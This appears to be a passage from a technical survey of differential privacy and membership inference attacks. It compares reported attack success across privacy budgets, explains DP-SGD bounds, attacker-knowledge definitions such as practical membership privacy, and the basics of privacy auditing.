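Attacks on diffusion models don't always drop straight to chance under DP. In *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) trained GANs (generative adversarial networks) and diffusion models on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A GAN trains a generator to produce images and a discriminator to tell them apart from real ones. Only the discriminator takes real images as input, so only it needs DP-SGD.

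| ε | AUC, GAN | AUC, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| No DP | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Attack success against the GAN falls almost to chance at ε = 10 and stays there. Against the diffusion model it declines more gradually, and the AUC of 0.60 at ε = 10 is clearly higher than anything Do and Alabi found at the same budget. Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Sebag and colleagues trained 20 shadow models to calibrate their attack, while DIME and its rivals use none. One study used images of digits and the other used faces, and Do and Alabi trained on only 1,000 images. With so few records, each one enters a larger share of the batches, so reaching the same ε takes more noise.

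Sebag and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the gap between GANs and diffusion models. They bound an attacker's advantage by how much a model's loss on any image can change when one training record is removed. For DP-SGD, this bound grows with the clipping limit, the learning rate, the number of steps and how sharply the loss responds to changes in the weights, and it shrinks with the number of records. The diffusion loss gives large weight to images with very little added noise, so it responds more sharply and the bound is larger.

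A higher upper bound allows more leakage but doesn't prove that more occurs, so this argument is weaker than it looks. The bound also doesn't include the noise multiplier, because the proof compares two training runs that receive identical noise. The theory therefore can't explain why the diffusion model's AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.52 as ε decreases. The experiment covers only one simple dataset and uses a different attack for each type of model, so part of the gap between the types may come from the attacks. Differences between attacks don't affect the decline within the diffusion column, where the attack is the same at every ε.

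A contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2025 gives a sharper example of leakage that depends on ε. It concerned federated learning, in which several organisations train models on their own data and share only the models with a central server. Four clients trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. There were far more variants than records, which makes it easy for models to memorise their training data. Contestants took the role of a dishonest server that also knew which records belonged to one of the clients.

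de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, describes the entry that ranked first against the models without DP and at ε = 200. It feeds the model's output probabilities to seven standard classifiers, each of which produces a membership score, and a final classifier combines those scores with the model's loss on the record. The comparison below sets this combined attack against a simplified LiRA, which uses no shadow models and judges a record's loss against the losses of known non-members.

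| Model | Combined, 1% FPR | Simplified LiRA, 1% FPR | Combined, 3% FPR | Simplified LiRA, 3% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 46.2% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |
| ε = 200 | 30.8% | 0% | 38.5% | 7.7% |
| ε = 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 1% FPR, an evaluator who had only the simplified LiRA would see no leakage at ε = 200 or at ε = 10 and might conclude that the curve is flat. The combined attack finds a clear difference between the two. But these percentages come from 13 member and 103 non-member soybean plants from a single client, so 30.8% is four plants. The final classifier was also trained on other records from the same client whose membership was known, which is more help than most attackers would have.

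The contest's blind test gives weaker support. Entrants had to assign each of 73 records to the right client or to none. The combined attack's accuracy fell from 53.4% without DP to 38.4% at ε = 200 and 24.7% at ε = 10, close to the roughly 26% expected from random assignment. The next-best entry at ε = 200 scored 28.8%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

As in the noise grid, the strictest model may have leaked nothing partly because it had learned so little. In a separate simulation of the full federated training, de Carvalho Bertoli measured final accuracy on a task with four possible answers. It was around 93% without DP, between 80% and 85% at ε = 200, and between 16% and 47% at ε = 10.

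Extra outputs can also raise an attack's success. A counterfactual explanation tells a user what small change to the input would have changed the model's decision, such as the extra income that would have turned a refused loan into an approved one. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, tested membership inference with and without access to such explanations. One of their classifiers predicts from brainwave recordings whether a person's eyes are open. The attack's accuracy was as follows:

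| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 26% | 43% |
| ε = 3 | 27% | 79% |
| ε = 5 | 38% | 74% |
| ε = 10 | 57% | 68% |
| No DP | 58% | 77% |

Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that a larger ε systematically weakens protection. Attack accuracy does rise at every step without explanations, but with them it is 43% at ε = 1, 79% at ε = 3 and 68% at ε = 10. The 79% is higher than the result for the model without DP. On a second dataset, of Wi-Fi signals, attack accuracy with explanations was 48%, 70%, 74% and 70% over the same four budgets.

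The figures are hard to interpret as amounts of leakage, so they are poor evidence about the shape of the curve. A coin toss is right 50% of the time, and an attack with 26% accuracy would reach 74% if all its answers were reversed. Accuracies that low suggest that the attack's threshold was wrong, and some of the rise with ε may come from the threshold moving closer to the right value.

These results are better evidence that explanations help an attacker, since having the explanations raised the attacker's accuracy at every budget on both datasets when DP was the only defence. The model's ε doesn't cover this extra leakage because the tool that produces the explanations uses the private training data a second time, without adding noise.

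### The 2019 exchange

Research on why measured leakage differs from ε goes back to 2019, when Jayaraman and Evans published *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*. They trained logistic regression models and neural networks over a wide range of privacy budgets and attacked each one. The guarantees allowed far more privacy loss than the attacks could measure. Few settings were useful in practice, because budgets that preserved accuracy gave meaningless guarantees and budgets with strong guarantees ruined the models. According to de Carvalho Bertoli's comparison of earlier work, the study tested several budgets but didn't report TPR at a low FPR.

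Jayaraman and Evans also compared methods of calculating ε. Newer methods need less noise to reach a given ε, and models trained with less noise leaked more. The newer methods therefore looked less private at the same stated ε, and some researchers described them as "relaxed" definitions of DP.

Erlingsson and colleagues objected to that description later the same year. They argued that a relaxed security guarantee normally assumes a weaker attacker, whereas the newer accounting methods assume the same attacker and calculate the worst case more precisely.

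The two positions are compatible because one applies when the stated ε is fixed and the other when the noise is fixed. A developer who switches accountants without changing the noise gets the same model with a smaller stated ε. A developer who switches but keeps the stated ε the same adds less noise, and the resulting model may leak more.

Erlingsson and colleagues warned practitioners against equating ε with real-world privacy without considering the context. Their own attack on the shopping-records classifier also showed the gap that Jayaraman and Evans had reported. Such a gap can close if a more precise analysis lowers the limit or a stronger attack raises the measured leakage.

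## Why a little noise removes most of the signal

At ε = 10,000 the best possible attacker would identify practically every member, yet the attacks on Brännvall's private CIFAR-10 models found fewer than 5%. The guarantee covers an attacker who watches every training step and knows every other record. Much of the gap arises because training mixes one record's influence on the finished model with that of thousands of others and with the noise from every step.

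### One record against an attacker who sees everything

In a single DP-SGD step, the attacker tries to tell whether the batch included the target record. The attacker sees the noisy sum of gradients and knows the current weights and all the other records in the batch, so it can calculate the other gradients and subtract them. This leaves either noise alone or noise plus the target's clipped gradient. The attacker also knows the target record, and therefore the direction of its gradient, so only the noise along that direction matters. That noise has standard deviation σC, and the record shifts the result by at most C. The result therefore follows one of two normal distributions whose means are at most C/(σC) = 1/σ standard deviations apart, so one step gives μ ≤ 1/σ.

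Now suppose the record takes part in k steps. Each step has fresh noise, so the attacker gets k independent measurements. Adding them multiplies the shift by k, but it multiplies the standard deviation of the noise only by √k, because independent errors partly cancel. The result is

$$\mu \;\le\; \frac{k/\sigma}{\sqrt{k}} = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{\sigma} .$$

Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on company emails for 2,700 steps with very little noise, σ = 1/256. Each step used about 880 of some 466,000 emails, so an email took part in about five steps on average. With k = 5, μ is 256 × √5, or about 572. Because sampling is random, an email could take part in every step, so a strict bound has to use k = 2,700, which gives a μ of about 13,300. The difference hardly matters, because even at μ = 572 the best attacker's error rate has more than 17,000 zeros after the decimal point.

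### What remains in the final model

Most real attackers never see the intermediate steps. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, calculated what an attacker can learn from the final weights alone if the loss is linear, which means that a record's gradient never changes during training. The final weights then depend on the sum of all the gradients and all the noise. A record that took part in k of the T steps contributed at most kC to that sum, but the noise comes from all T steps and has a standard deviation of σC√T. For a given k, this gives

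$$\mu \;\le\; \frac{k}{\sigma\sqrt{T}} .$$

With the email model's settings, μ falls from 572 to about 25 because the steps that leave the record out add noise but no signal. If the record takes part in every step, k equals T and the formula gives √T/σ again, so hiding the intermediate models provides no protection.

At a μ of 25, an attacker still almost never errs, so restricting the attacker to the final model doesn't explain the weak attack results. The formula is only a rule of thumb for neural networks, because their losses aren't linear. Steinke and colleagues built artificial cases in which more information leaks than the formula predicts. In one group, they designed the data so that the final weights encode the whole course of training.

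In realistic training, though, Steinke and colleagues measured less leakage than the formula predicts. They planted an artificial gradient of the maximum length in the training of CIFAR-10 classifiers and looked for it in the final weights. When all the other gradients were zero, the measured leakage came close to the formula. When the other gradients came from real photographs, it was much lower, although the attacker knew the planted gradient exactly in both cases. Part of the difference may be statistical, because they could run the version with zero gradients 100,000 times, compared with 512 for the real one. But they found the same pattern when they planted mislabelled images, which were easier to detect among blank images than among real ones.

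### Ordinary records have weaker signals

Both formulas assume that the record's gradient reaches the clipping limit at every step. A gradient one tenth as long produces one tenth of the shift and therefore one tenth of μ.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gradients Look Alike*, used this to calculate guarantees for individual records. The standard analysis assumes the most revealing possible model at every step, while theirs averages over the models that training tends to reach. They applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, most of them trained at ε = 10. Many records had a much stronger guarantee than the standard one, and for some, ε was less than a tenth as large. Most of the improvement came in the second half of training. Correctly classified records benefited most, because a record's gradient is short when the model already predicts it well.

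These guarantees hold even against an attacker who sees every step. But each applies only to one record in one dataset, so they can't replace ε, which covers everyone.

Similarity between records provides separate protection. If many photographs of ships push the weights in the same direction, one more ship is hard to detect unless the attacker knows exactly which other ships were in the training data. The attacker in the formal guarantee knows this and can subtract the other ships' effect. For an attacker who doesn't, the random choice of the other records works like noise, even when training adds none. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) uses this idea to derive guarantees for ordinary SGD against realistic attackers, and Lowy and colleagues used a similarly limited attacker to analyse DP with a large ε.

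### A worked example: the noisy average

The average of a dataset is simple enough to show how added noise and the variation between records combine. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, studied an attacker who knows the target record and the general population but not the other records in the dataset. Each of the n records consists of many independent measurements, and the publisher releases the average of each measurement with Gaussian noise. The target's leakage score is

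$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{(z_j - a_j)^2}{s_j^2 + \gamma^2} .$$

Here $z_j$ is the target's value for measurement j, $a_j$ is the population average and $s_j$ is the standard deviation between records. The amount of added noise is γ, scaled so that the noise in the published average has standard deviation γ/√n. For large datasets with many measurements, the Gaussian formula for the best TPR applies with μ = √m for this attacker and this record. The denominator adds $s_j^2$ and $\gamma^2$, so variation between the other records protects the target in exactly the same way as added noise.

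Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records with 5,000 measurements each. The records vary widely in 1,000 of the measurements, with a standard deviation of 1, and are nearly identical in the other 4,000, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A typical record lies one standard deviation from the average in every measurement, and an outlier lies three. The ε values below use δ = 10⁻⁵ and treat the outlier as the most extreme record allowed.

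| Added noise γ | ε | TPR at 1% FPR, typical record | TPR at 1% FPR, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 46.4% | >99.9% |
| 0.05 | about 2,100 | 10.5% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 43 | 7.6% | 64% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.7% | 4.1% |

Without noise, the typical record's score is 5,000/1,000 = 5, and Φ(−2.33 + √5) gives the 46.4%. Four fifths of that score comes from the 4,000 measurements in which records barely differ, because even a tiny deviation stands out there. Noise of 0.05 is five times as large as those deviations and removes 96% of their contribution. It has almost no effect on the other 1,000 measurements, where records vary twenty times as much. Weakening that part of the signal takes noise about as large as the natural variation, so the step from 0.05 to 0.5 changes little.

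The outlier's results follow the same pattern at a much higher level. At ε = 43 the attacker still finds it 64% of the time, compared with 7.6% for the typical record. An attack result averaged over a whole dataset mostly reflects typical records.

### Why epsilon keeps changing where the attacks do not

Between the second and third rows of the table, ε differs by a factor of almost 50, while the typical record's TPR differs by about three percentage points. The ε covers an attacker who knows all the other records, so only the added noise protects the target, not the variation among those records. The outlier's μ against that attacker is 3/γ, which rises from 6 to 60 when γ falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and has no upper limit as γ approaches zero. Against the attacker who doesn't know the other records, √m has an upper limit that depends on how much those records vary.

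The scale of ε exaggerates the contrast. For large μ, ε is roughly μ²/2, so reducing the noise tenfold makes ε about a hundred times larger. This is why ε changes roughly a hundredfold between σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01 in Brännvall's CIFAR-10 models. In *Robust Privacy* (2026), which studies defences that protect a model's answers to queries, reducing σ from 0.05 to 0.01 also raised ε sharply, from 3.25 million to 115 million.

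Less noise can also reduce some records' exposure relative to the worst case. For the tenth of MNIST records with the smallest influence, Thudi and colleagues found that leakage per step was a smaller share of the standard bound at ε = 10 than at ε = 1, and they concluded that more noise isn't always better for every record. A likely reason is that a less noisy model learns the common patterns sooner, after which ordinary records have small gradients. That would partly cancel the effect of raising ε.

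The noisy average reproduces the shape of the CIFAR-10 curve, a steep drop followed by a nearly flat stretch, but this doesn't prove that the cause is the same. A neural network is also trained on the same records repeatedly, which creates a signal that a single average doesn't have.

### Noise and overfitting

A model overfits when it learns details of its training records that don't help it with new ones. Its loss is then lower on those training records (members) than on other records (non-members), and most membership inference attacks rely on that difference.

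Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, derived the size of the difference for ordinary linear regression without DP. With n records and p input features, a record's expected loss is lower when it is in the training data by about

$$\frac{2\,e^2\,h}{n - p} .$$

In this formula, e is the record's error under the true relationship between inputs and outputs, and h is its squared distance from the average input, measured relative to the spread of the data. If one record is twice as far from the average as another and has three times the error, its loss gap is 4 × 9 = 36 times as large. When there are many more records than features, doubling the dataset roughly halves every record's gap. In a large dataset, the gaps for typical records are therefore too small to be much use to a loss-based attack.

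DP-SGD noise interferes with fitting individual details more than with learning general patterns. If a hundred records in a batch push the weights the same way, their gradients add up to a hundred times the push of one, while the noise stays the same. A detail found in only one record gets only that record's push against the same noise. Even the smallest noise in Brännvall's grid, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per weight, would form a vector of length about 100 in a network with a million weights, ten times the largest contribution a record can make. An attacker who knows the right direction can ignore nearly all of that noise, but the model still has to train with it. de Carvalho Bertoli describes the result as flattening the model's confidence on each record until members and non-members look the same.

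Other methods that reduce overfitting also weaken attacks. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on shopping records with several defences, including regularisation, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They then attacked the classifiers with simple tests based on the loss and on the uncertainty of the predictions.

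| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.8% | 87.5% | 10.2 | 57.3% |
| Early stopping | 96.9% | 89.6% | 7.3 | 55.1% |
| Weak regularisation | 94.9% | 89.3% | 5.6 | 53.3% |
| Medium regularisation | 92.6% | 88.4% | 4.3 | 52.2% |
| Weak regularisation and dropout | 90.0% | 87.1% | 2.9 | 51.9% |
| Strong regularisation | 77.8% | 76.2% | 1.6 | 50.9% |
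| DP-SGD, ε = 2.38 | 61.7% | 61.2% | 0.5 | 50.4% |

The AUC falls as the gap between training and test accuracy narrows. Regularisation with dropout brings the AUC within 1.5 percentage points of the DP-SGD result and keeps almost all of the original test accuracy, but it provides no DP guarantee. A near-chance AUC can therefore come from reduced overfitting alone, and it doesn't show that a model would withstand a stronger attack.

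Some records also remain exposed in models that overfit very little. Khalil and colleagues found that these are often outliers within their class, such as noisy or hard-to-classify examples. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) found much broader leakage in a language model trained without DP. To limit overfitting, they used the version of the model with the lowest loss on separate validation text. Their attack uses only the positions where the model's top prediction is wrong, and measures whether fine-tuning still raised the probability of the correct word. It identified 66.3% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack. Attacks that average over a whole text had missed most of the available signal.

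### Models that have learned too little to leak

A model that learned nothing from its training data can't reveal who was in it. Noise can therefore lower an attack's success either by masking individual records or by preventing the model from learning, which complicates every comparison between noise levels. Brännvall's CIFAR-100 and Location models at σ = 1 had barely learned their tasks, so their near-chance attack results are weak evidence of how well noise protects a useful model. The DP-SGD model in the table above has a similar problem, since its test accuracy is 26 percentage points below the undefended model's.

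Comparing models with equal accuracy separates the two effects. Brännvall's two middle CIFAR-10 models have almost the same accuracy, so a loss of accuracy doesn't explain why the curve stays flat between them.

The drop in leakage from no noise to σ = 0.01 is harder to interpret because accuracy fell at the same time. The grid doesn't include a noise-free model stopped early at the noisy model's accuracy, which would show how much of the drop came from learning less. Lower leakage doesn't require lower accuracy, though. On the shopping records, early stopping and weak regularisation each reduced the attack's AUC and made the model about two percentage points more accurate on new data.

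Another way to match models is to train the noisy one for longer. Mitchell and colleagues needed 2,700 steps at σ = 1/256 to reach the loss on new emails that clipped training without noise reached after about 1,325. Comparing the models after an equal number of steps would have favoured the noisy one in a leakage test, because it would have learned less. But the longer run uses each email about five times instead of two or three, which raises the formal μ and gives the model more chances to memorise the email.

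Matching the accuracy of other defences often requires an enormous ε. *Robust Privacy* describes this as a recurring problem in research on private deep learning, because at a small ε even a moderately sized network can become too inaccurate to deploy. Comparisons at equal accuracy therefore tend to use very little noise, which is why the paper's own DP-SGD models have ε values in the millions. These comparisons can show how much a little noise hinders a particular attack on a useful model, but at such values the DP guarantee places no practical limit on how well a better attack could do.

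## The attacker that epsilon assumes and the attackers that tests use

The DP guarantee makes four generous assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. An ordinary membership inference test replaces each with a weaker one, which usually lowers the measured leakage.

### Four worst-case assumptions

The guarantee assumes an attacker who knows every record except the target's. The standard analysis of DP-SGD also assumes the attacker knows the sum of all the other records' clipped gradients at each step, knowledge that *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) describes as "not realistically available". The attacker in an ordinary test knows only the population the records come from, so variation among the other records helps hide the target and the test finds less leakage.

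The guarantee also assumes that the attacker sees the model after every training step. Most tests give the attacker only the finished model, and many only let the attacker query it, which lowers the measured leakage further.

The guarantee must also hold for any dataset and any target record, including an empty dataset and extreme outliers, as Leemann and colleagues note. They cite an earlier argument that a model trained on pictures of cars may not need to protect a picture of a dog. A membership test averages over members and non-members from one population, so it measures less leakage than the most exposed record has.

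A test can instead overstate how much a model reveals about individual training records if it draws members and non-members from different populations. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (Izzo, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts blood pressure for patients with a certain chronic disease. If the non-members come from the general public, an attacker can succeed just by recognising who has the disease.

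Finally, the guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Such an attacker could calculate exactly how probable the released weights are under each dataset. For a neural network, this means accounting for every possible sequence of batches and noise. Practical attacks such as LiRA only approximate this calculation, so a test may miss an unknown amount of leakage.

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) defends using the worst-case attacker to define DP. A guarantee against the strongest attacker also covers weaker ones, doesn't depend on the dataset, and lets people compare algorithms. For randomised response, the worst case is also realistic, because each person's answer gets its own noise and knowing everyone else's answers doesn't help the attacker.

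Membership tests do share one assumption with the guarantee, which is that the attacker already has the target's full record and needs only a yes or no. Reconstructing an unknown record is much harder. Swanberg and colleagues bound an attacker's chance of success at any such goal, using the chance p of succeeding without the model. For one target and δ = 0, the bound is

$$\text{chance of success} \;\le\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 1/p} .$$

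This applies the odds rule to a different goal. At ε = 8, the probability that a guess is correct could rise from 50% to 99.97%, but from one in a billion to only about three in a million.

Swanberg and colleagues report that the best reconstruction attacks have failed against DP-SGD at ε values from 100 to a billion. The formula can explain these failures only in the lower part of that range. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so even if every combination were equally likely, the formula's limit would be close to 100% for any ε well above 17,000.

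### Practical membership privacy

Lowy and colleagues calculated how much protection DP algorithms give against an attacker who doesn't know the other records. Their definition, practical membership privacy (PMP), starts with a pool X of 2n records. The algorithm M runs on a dataset D of n records, drawn at random from the pool. The attacker knows the pool, the algorithm and its output, but not which half of the pool the algorithm used. With δ = 0, M satisfies PMP with parameter $\tilde\varepsilon$ if, for every record x in the pool and every set S of outputs,

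$$e^{-\tilde\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr[M(D) \in S \mid x \in D]}{\Pr[M(D) \in S \mid x \notin D]} \;\le\; e^{\tilde\varepsilon} .$$

The formula resembles the DP inequality, but its probabilities are also taken over the random choice of D. DP compares two particular datasets, while PMP compares the average over all halves of the pool that contain x with the average over all halves that don't. An average can't be more extreme than the most extreme value in it, so any algorithm with a DP parameter of ε has a PMP parameter of at most ε, and often much less.

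The accuracy limit has the same form as before. Half of all possible datasets contain x, so an attacker with PMP's limited knowledge correctly guesses whether x was included with probability at most $1/(1+e^{-\tilde\varepsilon})$. This limit holds for every record in the pool, including the most exposed one, however much computing power the attacker has.

The main example of Lowy and colleagues is the exponential mechanism, a DP algorithm that chooses one item from a fixed list. Each item has a loss that measures how badly it fits the data, and the mechanism chooses an item with probability proportional to

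$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon \times \text{loss}}{2\Delta}\right),$$

where Δ is the most that replacing one record can change any item's loss. For certain pools, the PMP parameter is 75 times smaller than ε. A mechanism with ε = 7.5 then has a PMP parameter of 0.1, which lowers the accuracy limit from 99.9% to 52.5%.

Only part of such a reduction comes from what the attacker doesn't know. In one simulation, a mechanism with an ε of about 28.5 chose a central point for six records with one measurement each. Considering only datasets drawn from the actual pool, instead of every possible dataset, lowered the parameter to 5. Removing the attacker's knowledge of the other records then lowered it to 2.14. That last step reduced the limit on the attacker's accuracy from 99.3% to 89.5%, so an attack could still succeed.

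Lowy and colleagues also analysed the Gaussian mechanism, which adds Gaussian noise to a result such as an average. Replacing the target x with another record x′ shifts the average, and larger shifts are easier to detect. The DP guarantee must cover the largest shift that the clipping limit allows, while the PMP bound averages over the 2n − 1 records in the pool that could replace the target.

In a simulation with 100 records of 20 measurements each, a DP parameter of 10 gave a PMP parameter below 0.9, which corresponds to an accuracy limit of about 71%. Much of the gap between the two parameters again came from the data, because the clipping limit allowed two records to be 100 units apart, while typical records were only about 6 apart. The simulation also used δ = 0.01, which is loose for 100 records.

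Unusual records weaken the effect because the PMP parameter must cover every record in the pool, so a single outlier can determine its value. In the one-measurement simulations, the parameter approached zero when the records were nearly identical and moved closer to ε as they spread out.

Extreme outliers appeared to have the opposite effect. Lowy and colleagues multiplied two of the 12 records in a pool by 100, then clipped every record to a length of at most 50. The PMP parameter was only about 0.12 at ε = 10. They explain that an attacker can easily infer the target's membership if they know the other records, including the outliers, but not if they know less.

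The geometry of the simulation suggests that the fall from 10 to 0.12 happens mostly because ε overstated the risk from this mechanism, and only a little because the attacker knew less. All the items on the mechanism's list were at distance 1 from the origin, so an outlier at distance 50 was between 49 and 51 away from each of them. The distance common to all items makes Δ large but cancels out of the selection probabilities. Replacing one record can therefore change the relative probability of any two items by a factor of at most about $e^{0.4}$, so even an attacker who knew all the other records would be right at most 60% of the time.

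These simulations also differ greatly from neural network training. The exact calculation for the exponential mechanism goes through every possible half of the pool, so the datasets had only six records. Lowy and colleagues expect the PMP parameter to shrink further relative to ε in larger datasets. They show that a large ε can coexist with strong protection against realistic attackers, but they didn't analyse DP-SGD, so their results don't establish how much protection a given network has.

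### Related definitions

Several other definitions also limit what the attacker knows. Gaussian membership inference privacy, from Leemann and colleagues, uses the same bell-curve comparison as μ-GDP, but it assumes an attacker who is given a random record from the population and doesn't know the rest of the dataset. Its trade-off curve averages over records, while PMP covers each record in the pool separately, so a few exposed outliers affect PMP more.

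Provable membership inference privacy, from Izzo and colleagues, also assumes that the training data is drawn at random from a known pool. It requires that no attacker guess any record's membership correctly more than 50% + η of the time. Any algorithm with a finite ε satisfies it because of the usual DP accuracy limit, with η at about ε/4 when ε is small. But because the definition limits only average accuracy, an algorithm can satisfy it and still very occasionally publish a training record in full. That algorithm fails PMP, since the published record proves membership and makes the likelihood ratio infinite.

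Thudi and others (2022) instead kept the DP guarantee as it is and used it to bound the success rate of membership inference. *Statistical Privacy* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows the exact distribution of each entry in a database but not the entries themselves.

### When only the final model is released

Other researchers let the attacker keep its knowledge of the data and take away the intermediate models. The standard accountant's ε keeps growing with every training step. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the privacy loss of the final model stops growing at some point, under three main conditions:

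- The loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually as the weights change.
- The algorithm keeps the weights inside a bounded region.

Their proof compares two training runs whose datasets differ in one record. The bounded region limits how far apart the runs' weights can be, however long training lasts. If the loss is convex and smooth and the learning rate is small enough, a gradient step on the same data never moves the weights further apart. The new noise added at each step also helps hide the distance between them. The final model's privacy loss therefore depends only on the last stretch of training.

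Up to a constant factor, the growth stops after nR/(Lη) steps, where n is the number of records, R the width of the region, L the largest gradient length and η the learning rate. With 10,000 records, R = 10, L = 1 and η = 0.1, that is about a million steps, or 10,000 passes over the data in batches of 100. Shorter runs don't benefit from this result. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the threshold grows only with the logarithm of n.

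Logistic regression can meet these conditions, but neural networks generally don't, because their losses aren't convex. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) gave early bounds without convexity, for training that keeps the weights in a bounded region or penalises large weights. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) replaced convexity and smoothness with a weaker limit on how abruptly the gradient can change. Without convexity, gradient steps can push the two runs apart, so the privacy loss takes longer to level off and ends up higher. Chien and Li acknowledge that the constants in their bound become large for neural networks.

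Newer work also requires convexity. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, add noise once, to the loss function before training, and then run ordinary gradient descent. They prove a privacy guarantee for the final weights without adding up the privacy loss of each step, but only for strongly convex models such as regularised logistic regression.

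Some condition on the loss is unavoidable. In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) built a loss function that accumulates evidence about the target in the model's weight. At each step, the gradient measures how strongly the latest noisy update suggests that the target is present and adds this to a running total. The total is stored in the leading digits of the weight, where the noise is too small to change it. The final weight therefore reveals as much as all the intermediate ones, and in tests at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10 the measured leakage matched the standard bound. The construction relies on rounding, which makes the gradient jump abruptly, so it doesn't contradict Chien and Li. Annamalai leaves open whether ordinary neural network losses can leak this much.

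In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) inserted artificial gradients into the training of neural networks. When they inserted a gradient at every step, hiding the intermediate models gave no extra privacy. When they inserted one at only some steps and batches were small relative to the noise, they found strong evidence of extra privacy, though less than theory gives for convex losses.

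The linear-loss formula of Steinke and colleagues gives an unproven estimate for networks in ordinary use. They compared it with the standard ε for image classifiers and for Gemma 2, a language model they fine-tuned on written conversations. The last column gives the lower bound on ε that they measured with planted records.

| Model | Batch size | Standard ε | Final-model estimate of ε | Measured lower bound |
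|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

For Gemma 2, the standard ε rises from 8 to 26 as the batch size falls, while the final-model estimate and the measured leakage hardly change. The three Gemma models also predict text about equally well. If the estimate is right, the rise in ε reflects only what an attacker could learn from the intermediate models, so we shouldn't expect a test of the final model to detect it. The estimate is still about 6, while the measured leakage is about 2. This gap could exist because the tests are weak or because the true leakage is lower than the estimate.

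### The objection to assuming a weaker attacker

A developer can keep intermediate models secret but can't control what an attacker knows about the data. Colleagues may have helped collect it, some of the records may be public, and later releases can reveal more. An algorithm that relies on the attacker not knowing some of the data can fail completely once the attacker learns it.

Lowy and colleagues give an example of such an algorithm. The pool contains the numbers 0 to 5, the dataset is three of them, and the algorithm publishes the remainder when their sum is divided by 6, with no noise added. Suppose it publishes 5, and the attacker wants to know whether 0 was in the dataset. Ten possible datasets contain 0, and two of them give 5: {0, 1, 4} and {0, 2, 3}. Of the ten that don't contain 0, only {2, 4, 5} gives 5. The odds that 0 was in the dataset are therefore 2 to 1.

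No output changes the odds for any number by more than a factor of 2, so the algorithm has a PMP parameter of ln 2, about 0.69, and an accuracy limit of 67%. With six records drawn from a pool of 12, a similar algorithm has a parameter below 0.08 and a limit of about 52%. But anyone who knows all the other records can subtract them from the published sum and recover the last one exactly, so the algorithm has no finite ε.

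Repeated releases cause the same problem without an insider. Suppose an organisation publishes such a sum for a larger dataset, then publishes it again after one person leaves. Each sum alone may reveal very little, but the difference between them is that person's record. DP's composition property covers repeated releases, but Lowy and colleagues acknowledge that PMP doesn't compose in the same way. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) proves bounds for repeated queries against attackers with limited knowledge by randomly dividing the records into separate parts. Neural network training reuses the same records, so this approach doesn't apply directly.

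Lowy and colleagues respond that they use PMP to understand DP and don't recommend it as a substitute. The sum has only a PMP guarantee, while the exponential mechanism in their main example has both a PMP parameter of 0.1 and an ε of 7.5. The PMP parameter helps explain why an attacker who knows only the pool would barely beat chance. If the attacker knows more than that, only the ε of 7.5 still applies.

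## Audits that test the guarantee more directly

A privacy audit attacks a training algorithm and uses the attack's error rates to calculate a lower bound on the true ε, called the empirical epsilon. It resembles an ordinary membership test, but the auditor picks conditions that favour the attack and that the DP guarantee still covers. Usually the auditor plants a canary, a record designed to be easy to detect. The privacy accountant's calculation gives an upper bound, so if both calculations are right, the true ε lies between the two.

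### From error rates to a lower bound

An audit of finished models works as follows:

1. Choose a training set and a canary, such as a blank image or a photograph with the wrong label.
2. Train many models with the canary and many without it.
3. Measure each model's loss on the canary, and guess that the model trained on it if the loss is below a threshold.
4. Count the correct and incorrect guesses, and calculate the lowest TPR and the highest FPR that are consistent with the counts.
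5. Convert those two limits into a lower bound on ε.

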